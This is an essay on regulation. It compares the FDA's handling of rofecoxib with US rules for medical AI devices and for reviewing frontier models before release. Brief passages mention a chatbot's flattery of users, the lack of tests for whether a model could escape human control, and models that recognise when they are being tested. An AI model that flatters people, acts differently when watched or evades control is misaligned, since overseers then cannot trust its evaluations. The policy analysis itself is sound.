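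Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate hearing that finding no sign of a risk in 5,000 patients was "pretty reassuring". So few of those patients had heart attacks that the finding should have been only slightly reassuring. One of the FDA's own reviewers had written in 1999 that the agency needed more data to settle a theoretical concern about heart attacks and blood clots.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

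Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, a related enzyme involved in inflammation. Merck set up a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach. The trial included 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For up to 56 weeks, half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the usual dose, and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day.

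Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this type of drug. But *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*, in which the consumer group Public Citizen sought a ban on two similar drugs, reports that 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Jüni and colleagues note that the FDA's files show a fivefold difference, not the fourfold one in the published trial results.

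Merck learned of VIGOR's results in March 2000. The trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than a placebo, because it would have been unethical to leave people in pain for so long. The results could therefore have meant that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck decided that naproxen was preventing them. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate that naproxen reduces clotting much as aspirin does, and that two trials in patients with memory problems had found no difference between rofecoxib and a placebo.

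The idea that naproxen prevented heart attacks was reasonable to test, but the drug would have had to prevent 80% of them to explain a fivefold difference by itself. No large randomised trial had shown that it prevented any. Jüni and colleagues combined 11 observational studies and found a reduction of only 14%, with Merck-funded studies tending to find larger reductions. If naproxen reduces the risk by 14%, rofecoxib must still have made heart attacks about 4.3 times as likely in VIGOR. Ten of the 11 studies appeared in 2002 or later, so Merck could not have known this figure in 2000, but its explanation became less plausible every year.

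The FDA received the results in June 2000 and discussed them with outside experts in February 2001, but the drug's label did not change until 11 April 2002. Kweder said that such changes normally take a few months at most, and that the agency had been collecting more data. The new label described the VIGOR results and advised patients not to take the high dose for more than five days. Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, said the new label did not affect how often doctors prescribed that dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*; Graham, 2004).

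### The trial that ended sales

Merck also hoped that rofecoxib would prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Its APPROVe trial was meant to last three years and enrolled 2,586 people who had already had polyps. They took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the usual dose, or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives yearly rates of 1.5% and 0.78%, a difference of about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year.

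Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that the trial's independent safety board recommended stopping it. Merck received the data on 24 September 2004 and withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September.

Merck said the extra risk began only after 18 months of daily use. The trial had too few events to show this, especially once those were split into an early and a late period. Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, later followed most of the patients for at least a year after treatment ended. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups did not change much over time, so people who took rofecoxib for only a few months may also have been at risk.

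### How many people did it harm?

Graham had spent almost three years studying the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) compared people on rofecoxib with people on celecoxib, a similar drug. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was about 1.5 times as high on the usual dose of rofecoxib as on celecoxib, and 3.6 times as high on larger doses, although the second figure is based on only ten cases.

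They also estimated the harm across the United States:

extra cases = patient-years of use × usual yearly risk × (relative risk − 1)

Pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, 17.6% of them for the high dose. The published total implies that each prescription lasted about 25 days, which makes 7.3 million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year). Graham and colleagues took the relative risk (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it) from two trials, using 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the usual dose from APPROVe. Rofecoxib then caused about 88,000 extra heart attacks if 7.9 in 1,000 users would have had one each year anyway, and about 140,000 if 12.4 in 1,000 would have.

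Gilmartin called such estimates "just speculation", because heart attacks have many causes and the risk in APPROVe appeared late. Kweder also stressed that the figures came from a mathematical model. They are right that nobody counted these cases, and the result depends heavily on which relative risks are used. Graham's estimate was only about 28,000 cases with the relative risks from the Kaiser records. But even the lowest estimate is very large for a painkiller that had many alternatives.

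### When was the risk detectable?

Jüni and colleagues ran a cumulative meta-analysis, adding trials in the order their data became available and recalculating the combined result each time. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and patients on rofecoxib were 2.3 times as likely to have a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The researchers concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

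Merck could reply that 24 of the 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the argument about naproxen still applied to part of the analysis. In trials against a placebo, the relative risk was only 1.04, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so these trials could not rule out a tripling of the risk.

A later analysis combined all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reports that by December 2000 the rate of deaths and clotting events was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo. As more data came in, the ratio was 1.35 by June 2001, 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004. The first estimate was too high, but a protective effect of naproxen cannot explain any of these results, because the comparison was with placebo.

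The choice of outcome also affected the estimated risk. In its combined analyses, Merck counted heart attacks together with other events such as strokes, which rofecoxib did not seem to increase in the arthritis trials. It had found either no increase in risk or an increase only in comparison with naproxen. When Jüni and colleagues combined outcomes in a similar way, the relative risk fell from 2.24 to 1.55.

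### Where the five years went

Detection delay has three parts, and for rofecoxib they were very unequal:

| Part of the delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Until there were enough data to suspect harm | May 1999 to March 2000 | 10 months |
| Until Merck interpreted the data correctly | March 2000 to 24 September 2004 | 54 months |
| Until Merck withdrew the drug | 24 to 30 September 2004 | 6 days |

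Even if gathering the evidence took until the end of 2000, when the combined evidence was stronger, interpreting it still took another 45 months. OpenAI recognised its chatbot's flattery in three days, partly because it had no other explanation to rule out.

Merck had a strong financial reason to prefer the naproxen explanation, since rofecoxib brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, or about $200 million a month. Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and acting meant admitting that it might have made a mistake. He told the Senate that managers had pressed for changes to the Kaiser study's conclusions about the high dose. Kweder rejected this description of the agency but did not object to an independent safety office.

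Graham also complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was harmful. Requiring strong evidence protects patients from useless drugs before approval, but after approval it leaves them exposed while scientists argue. A regulator that withdrew drugs on weak evidence would also do harm, though, and rofecoxib did protect many people's stomachs.

The FDA could have restricted the high dose in 2000 without settling the argument about naproxen. VIGOR had tested that dose, and most patients didn't need it. In Graham and colleagues' calculation, the high dose accounted for 18% of prescriptions but about 46% of the extra cases.

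### Why doctors didn't notice

A heart attack is as obvious as the computer crashes caused by CrowdStrike's update, but its cause is harder to identify. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on rofecoxib, and an average of one a year would have a heart attack without the drug. If the drug doubles the risk, the average rises to two. But even without the drug, two or more would have heart attacks in about one year in four, and each patient may also smoke, be old or have high blood pressure.

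The proportion of users' cases that a drug causes is:

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If the relative risk is 2, the drug causes half the heart attacks among its users, but nobody can tell which half. If a drug makes a very rare illness 1,000 times as common, it causes 99.9% of the cases among its users, so even a few cases should make doctors suspicious.

Merck's trials also enrolled unusually healthy people, so most of those at highest risk of harm were missing. Jüni and colleagues report about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in the trials' comparison groups. Among patients in Tennessee's public insurance programme, where more than 40% of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease, the rate was 11.6. Detecting a doubling of the heart attack rate would take about 40,000 patient-years at the trials' rate, but only about 5,000 at Tennessee's.

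### Finding side effects after approval

Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons; Kweder put the FDA's long-term figure at 2.7%. Other safety problems are much more common. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems with about a third of them later led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning on the label or a public safety notice from the FDA. For these drugs, the median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years.

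Regulators have long relied on voluntary reports from doctors and patients who suspect a side effect. These work best for unusual illnesses. Graham describes how reports of a rare bowel injury came in large numbers after the FDA approved Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. Voluntary reports work badly for heart attacks, which give a doctor no particular reason to suspect a drug. They also don't show how many people took the drug without harm, so they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported.

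In 2007, after the rofecoxib withdrawal, Congress told the FDA to build a system that actively looks for harm. That system, Sentinel, has been fully operational since 2016. Insurers and health care organisations run the FDA's analysis on patient records kept on their own computers and send back summary results. This lets the FDA compare the users of two drugs across millions of people without waiting for doctors to suspect a problem.

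Moslemzadeh and colleagues used data from British family doctors to test how soon such records could have revealed rofecoxib's harm. They compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and found a clear link with rofecoxib after three years of sales. They also compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. Smoking habits and other lasting differences between people cannot distort this second comparison, which showed a link after two years.

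That estimate was probably inflated. The estimated risk was almost four times as high after two years, but only 1.8 times as high over the whole period. The paper acknowledges that growing sales can exaggerate the result, because patients become more likely to be taking a drug in any later period. The researchers also knew which drug and illnesses to check, whereas a regulator screening 1,000 drugs for links with 100 illnesses would get about 2,500 false alarms at the usual statistical threshold, even if every drug were harmless.

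Rofecoxib had been on sale in Britain for two years by May 2001, more than a year after VIGOR, so the records would not have given the first warning. But they could have helped settle how to interpret VIGOR, because the second method doesn't compare rofecoxib with naproxen. If the FDA and Merck had accepted that evidence in mid-2001, the drug could have left the market three years earlier.

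## Approval before release: US rules for medical AI and for frontier models

The FDA missed rofecoxib's main danger, but the pills patients took in 2004 contained the same molecule as the pills in the trials. AI products, by contrast, can change every few weeks. US officials are trying to write release rules for two kinds of AI that change this fast: software that counts as a medical device, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

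### Clearance by resemblance

A company can usually get clearance to sell a medical device in the United States by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Most devices never go through anything like a drug's three phases of trials. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and if its technology differs, the company must show that it is as safe and effective and raises no new kind of safety question. For example, a company with software that finds bleeding in brain scans might use stored scans to compare the software's accuracy with a cleared product's.

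Comparing a new device with its predicate avoids repeated work when the two differ only slightly, but slight differences can add up. Suppose reviewers accept each new device even if it detects 2% fewer cases than its predicate. After ten generations, the newest device could detect about 18% fewer cases than the original. These comparisons also can't show that a device helps patients if nobody showed that the original did.

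A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new clearance, so a company that retrained its software every month might have to apply every month. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without applying again. For example, the plan for the brain-scan software might let its maker retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of test scans.

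The FDA is then approving a procedure for making new versions as well as the version under review. This suits software much better, but it makes the test more important. If every update were tested on the same scans, the updates would gradually fit the software to those scans.

### Three devices tested on patients' health

Lunde (2026) searched for trials and papers on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The results appeared in the journal *PLOS Digital Health*:

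| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial, which researchers plan before collecting the data | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or return to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

The other devices may still have been tested, since a company can support its application with accuracy tests on stored data. A trial that counts deaths would make little sense for software that only sharpens an image. The search may also have missed trials that companies didn't register or ran under another name. But even if Lunde found only one in ten evaluations of patients' health, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of devices.

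Accuracy is a surrogate endpoint here. Software that finds more small tumours may save lives, or it may lead surgeons to remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Lunde blames the shortage of better evidence on clearance by predicate, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of organising trials across several hospitals.

Trials of software can be easier than trials of drugs, because a computer can randomly assign each scan to ordinary or AI-assisted reading, much as Bing assigns its users in experiments. Swedish researchers did this in MASAI, a breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Outcomes still take time to appear, but patients are far easier to recruit when they are coming for a scan anyway. Such trials are therefore scarce largely because regulators and hospitals rarely ask for them.

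### TEMPO: patients first, authorisation later

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. A generative model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing it with an older device on a fixed set of cases is less informative.

A pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets some of these products reach patients anyway. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 with these main conditions:

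- The device must be for one of four areas: early or established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, which count as two, muscle and joint problems, and mental health.
- The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area.
- Patients receive the device through ACCESS, a Medicare programme that links payment to improvements in patients' health.
- The manufacturer must collect, monitor and report data on how the device performs in real use.

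In return, the FDA does not enforce its requirement for marketing authorisation. This does not mean the FDA has found the device safe and effective, which the data are supposed to help establish.

TEMPO resembles a staged rollout, but it may lack a good comparison group. People often seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would improve without it. If 60% of patients feel better after three months of using a therapy app, the FDA can't tell how much the app helped unless it also knows what happened to similar patients who didn't use it. A small pilot can also miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients has a serious incident, the true rate could still be about 1 in 333.

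### Examining software like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess medical devices that use generative AI, before and after sale. The assessment would start with the device's risk, measured by the kind of task it performs and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. The company would then put the device through a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training and examination of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The FDA took comments until 19 October and has not yet made a rule.

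Medical examinations work partly because examiners know which abilities usually go together in people. A candidate who can explain a difficult diagnosis can almost certainly read a date of birth, but a model may do the first and fail at the second. Doctors' mistakes also vary, so a second opinion may catch one doctor's misreading of a symptom, whereas copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake for every similar patient. For software, the clinical stage of the assessment is therefore more important than an examination score.

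The FDA also has not decided how well a device must perform to be approved. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician. Half of all clinicians are worse than the median, so a device that only matched it would improve on the care many patients get now, but it would be worse for patients who already have an excellent doctor.

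The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well. A company that gets an easier approval has little reason to look hard for faults later, so the trade is worthwhile only if the FDA can check the data itself and suspend the product quickly. Regulators had worrying trial results on rofecoxib for four years and did little with them.

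Many companies build medical devices on another developer's AI model and may not know how the model works or when it will change. The FDA has proposed letting model developers voluntarily give it confidential files about their systems, which it could consult when reviewing a device.

The FDA still does not oversee commercial chatbots. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health. Limbic must report to the FDA on its phone therapy, but a general chatbot can have much the same conversation with far more people without its developer having to report anything. This difference gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, said many are staying in unregulated areas until the rules are clear because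 "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### The order of 2 June 2026

The US government had only voluntary agreements covering frontier models when President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials first proposed a 90-day review of such models before release. The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

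The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
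4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The test covers cyberattacks, so it would not have caught ChatGPT's flattery. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day the order was issued, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers would still control when they released their models.

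The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that had been testing frontier models. The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But no law sets out CAISI's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so officials can easily change them.

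A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing privately, and that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

### A voluntary system with the force of a licence

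Within ten days of the order, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ends public access to them |
| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
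| 4 August | Officials take companies through the finished framework, which the White House doesn't plan to publish |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that officials at the testing centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the June and July events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for the result, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its product will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get permission.

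The restrictions did not last. OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch, and Anthropic later released newer versions of Fable. The restrictions may have been justified, and the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But other developers could learn very little from either case. A developer that doesn't know why a model failed can't use the decision to make the next one safer, whereas a company whose drug is rejected by the FDA learns which evidence was missing and can design its next trial to supply it.

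It makes sense to keep some of the tests secret, because attackers could learn from published tasks and developers could train their models to pass them. These reasons don't apply to the rules for running the process. Yet only participating companies can see the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

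The NSA also both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres with security clearance assess the models, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would reveal the dangerous details. CAISI, which might have provided a second opinion, has moved closer to the White House. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries the November report and gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

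### Proposals to approve models as the FDA approves drugs

Some people want a formal approval system to replace this improvised one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, argued in October 2026 for approving AI models the way governments approve drugs, according to *Entrepreneur*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had proposed a version of this idea in *Safe before sale* (2023), with checkpoints throughout a model's development and use. At each checkpoint, developers would have to show that the model was safe enough to continue.

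Other proposals differ mainly in what happens when a model does badly:

| Scheme | Who tests or reviews | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Security agencies, if the developer agrees | No, according to the order |
| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | CAISI, for every frontier model | No |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | A government testing system modelled on aviation safety | Yes, and it can reverse a release |
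| Drug approval | The company runs trials and the FDA reviews them | Yes |

OpenAI published its plan on the same day as the order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the plan line by line and finds that its central requirement is weaker than it looks. Developers would have to submit models to CAISI, but CAISI could not block their release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to review every model on time.

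Drug regulation once worked in a similar way. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data, until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. Even without automatic approval, deadlines can affect safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's target dates later had more safety problems than others, although the agency disputed some of their data.

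OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial interests in these proposals. Large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that cheaper Chinese models could be shut out of the US market. These interests are a reason to examine the details of the proposals, particularly who pays and which models they cover, but they aren't evidence that testing is a bad idea.

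A permanent system would need an act of Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to create one without it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would also require testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

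### Who has to prove what

The biggest change under drug-style approval would be that developers couldn't release an AI model while its safety was unknown. Companies already can't sell a new drug in that situation, but AI developers usually can release a model, which leaves someone else to find any dangers. Under the June order, the government has at most 30 days to find them. The developer has had the model for longer, knows how it was trained and can run far more tests, so it makes sense to ask the developer for evidence that the model is safe.

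Supporters can also argue that a legal requirement leads to better tests. The 1962 law required companies to show with controlled studies that their drugs worked. Before that, they had to show only that the drugs were safe. When experts reviewed the older drugs, the FDA eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Companies had sold these for years and had little reason to find out whether they worked. AI developers might likewise invest much more in measuring dangerous behaviour if they couldn't sell a model without the results.

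But the 1962 law mostly spread a method that already existed. Medical researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, and they agreed on how to read the results. In AI, by contrast, Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure whether a model could escape human control or how far it is speeding up AI research, and no agreed method even for cyber or biological dangers. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it tests. Models that can recognise when they are being tested make such methods harder to develop.

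A poor test would still stop some dangerous models. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches half of them but also fails 10% of the safe models. It blocks 5 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. Of the 86 that pass, 5 are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models falls from 10% to about 6%. That improvement disappears if people trust an "approved" model so much that they give it twice as much access to their money, files and machines.

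Khan therefore worries most about the order in which Congress acts. OpenAI's plan would override state laws on frontier AI, including one already in force in California. If it did so before the federal tests were ready, there would be a period with neither state laws nor federal tests. Congress could avoid this by starting with published safety reports, which the large developers already produce, and leaving the state laws in place until CAISI has tests that work.

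### Products that keep changing

A chemist who alters a drug late in development has to start again with animal studies. The same rule would be impractical for AI, because OpenAI changes ChatGPT's behaviour every few weeks or months and can alter its system prompt in an evening. The rule might also make models less safe, since developers would leave known faults in place for longer if each repair needed a new approval.

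The FDA already approves some planned changes to medical devices in advance, and this approach fits frontier models much better. A regulator could approve a developer's process for updating a model: which changes it may make, which tests the model must pass with those changes combined, how many users receive the update at first and what triggers a rollback. The developer would have to apply again for a change that made the model much more capable.

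The range of uses for a general-purpose model is harder to deal with. The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness and can weigh its benefits and harms in patients who have that illness. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one use, and nobody can calculate a single balance of benefit and harm for homework, legal advice and malware. Drug approval doesn't strictly limit use either, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses, but each prescription still involves a doctor and one patient.

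The June order avoids much of this difficulty by testing for one danger. Such a narrow approval is more practical than an "FDA for AI" that promises general safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out mandatory approval while developing the measurements it would need. Monitoring, liability and the rules of each profession would then deal with everyday harms, such as bad medical advice.

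### What delay costs

If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims may eventually appear in the statistics. Deaths caused by delaying a good drug are harder to see, because the patients die of an illness they already had and few ever learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this difference makes officials too cautious.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in a 2005 working paper that the benefits were equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later had to be withdrawn. They calculated the benefits by converting economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients, and their estimate of the losses leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market. Reviews became faster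 mainly because the FDA could hire more staff, and it didn't have to lower its standards. This suggests that an AI regulator's budget could matter as much as its powers.

A release delay matters more in a faster-moving field. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that AI models can complete become about 21% longer in 30 days, 77% longer in 90 days and ten times longer in a year. A model that spent a year in something like a phase III trial would be obsolete by the time it was released. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US limits on releases could also shift sales to Chinese competitors. This is a serious objection to long reviews, but it carries little weight against a 12-day delay.

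A simple calculation shows when a review is worth the wait:

harm prevented × chance that the review prevents it > daily benefit of the new model × days of delay

Delaying a new model's release forfeits only its improvement over existing models, which people can keep using during the review. If that improvement is worth $10 million a day, a 30-day review costs $300 million. A review with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster is then worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $30 billion, about three times VWO's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but this calculation shows why a short review for catastrophic risks is much easier to defend than a long one for minor faults.

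### Releasing to a few people first

Gradual release costs less than a long review and tests a model in real use. It is better than holding the model back until every test is complete if the faults do only a little damage to each user and a rollback can end them.

It works less well against deliberate misuse, because one person may be enough to cause a disaster. If each user has an independent chance q of attempting a serious attack,

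chance that at least one of n users attempts it = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 10,000 randomly chosen users will try, and it is nearly certain that at least one of a million will. Bing needs randomly chosen users for a fair comparison, but the first users of a dangerous model should be people the developer has reason to trust. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos to a limited group of companies and organisations so that they could look for weaknesses in their software. Such users can repair many flaws before attackers get the same tool. But they aren't typical users, so the developer will learn little from them about how the model responds to a lonely teenager or a confused patient.

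Monitoring also can't prevent harm that is done before anyone notices it. If someone uses a hosted model to design a dangerous virus, the company can shut down the model but can't recall the virus. The case for advance approval is therefore strongest for publishing the weights of a highly capable model, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. A regulator could ask for results from several months of hosted use before deciding whether to allow publication.
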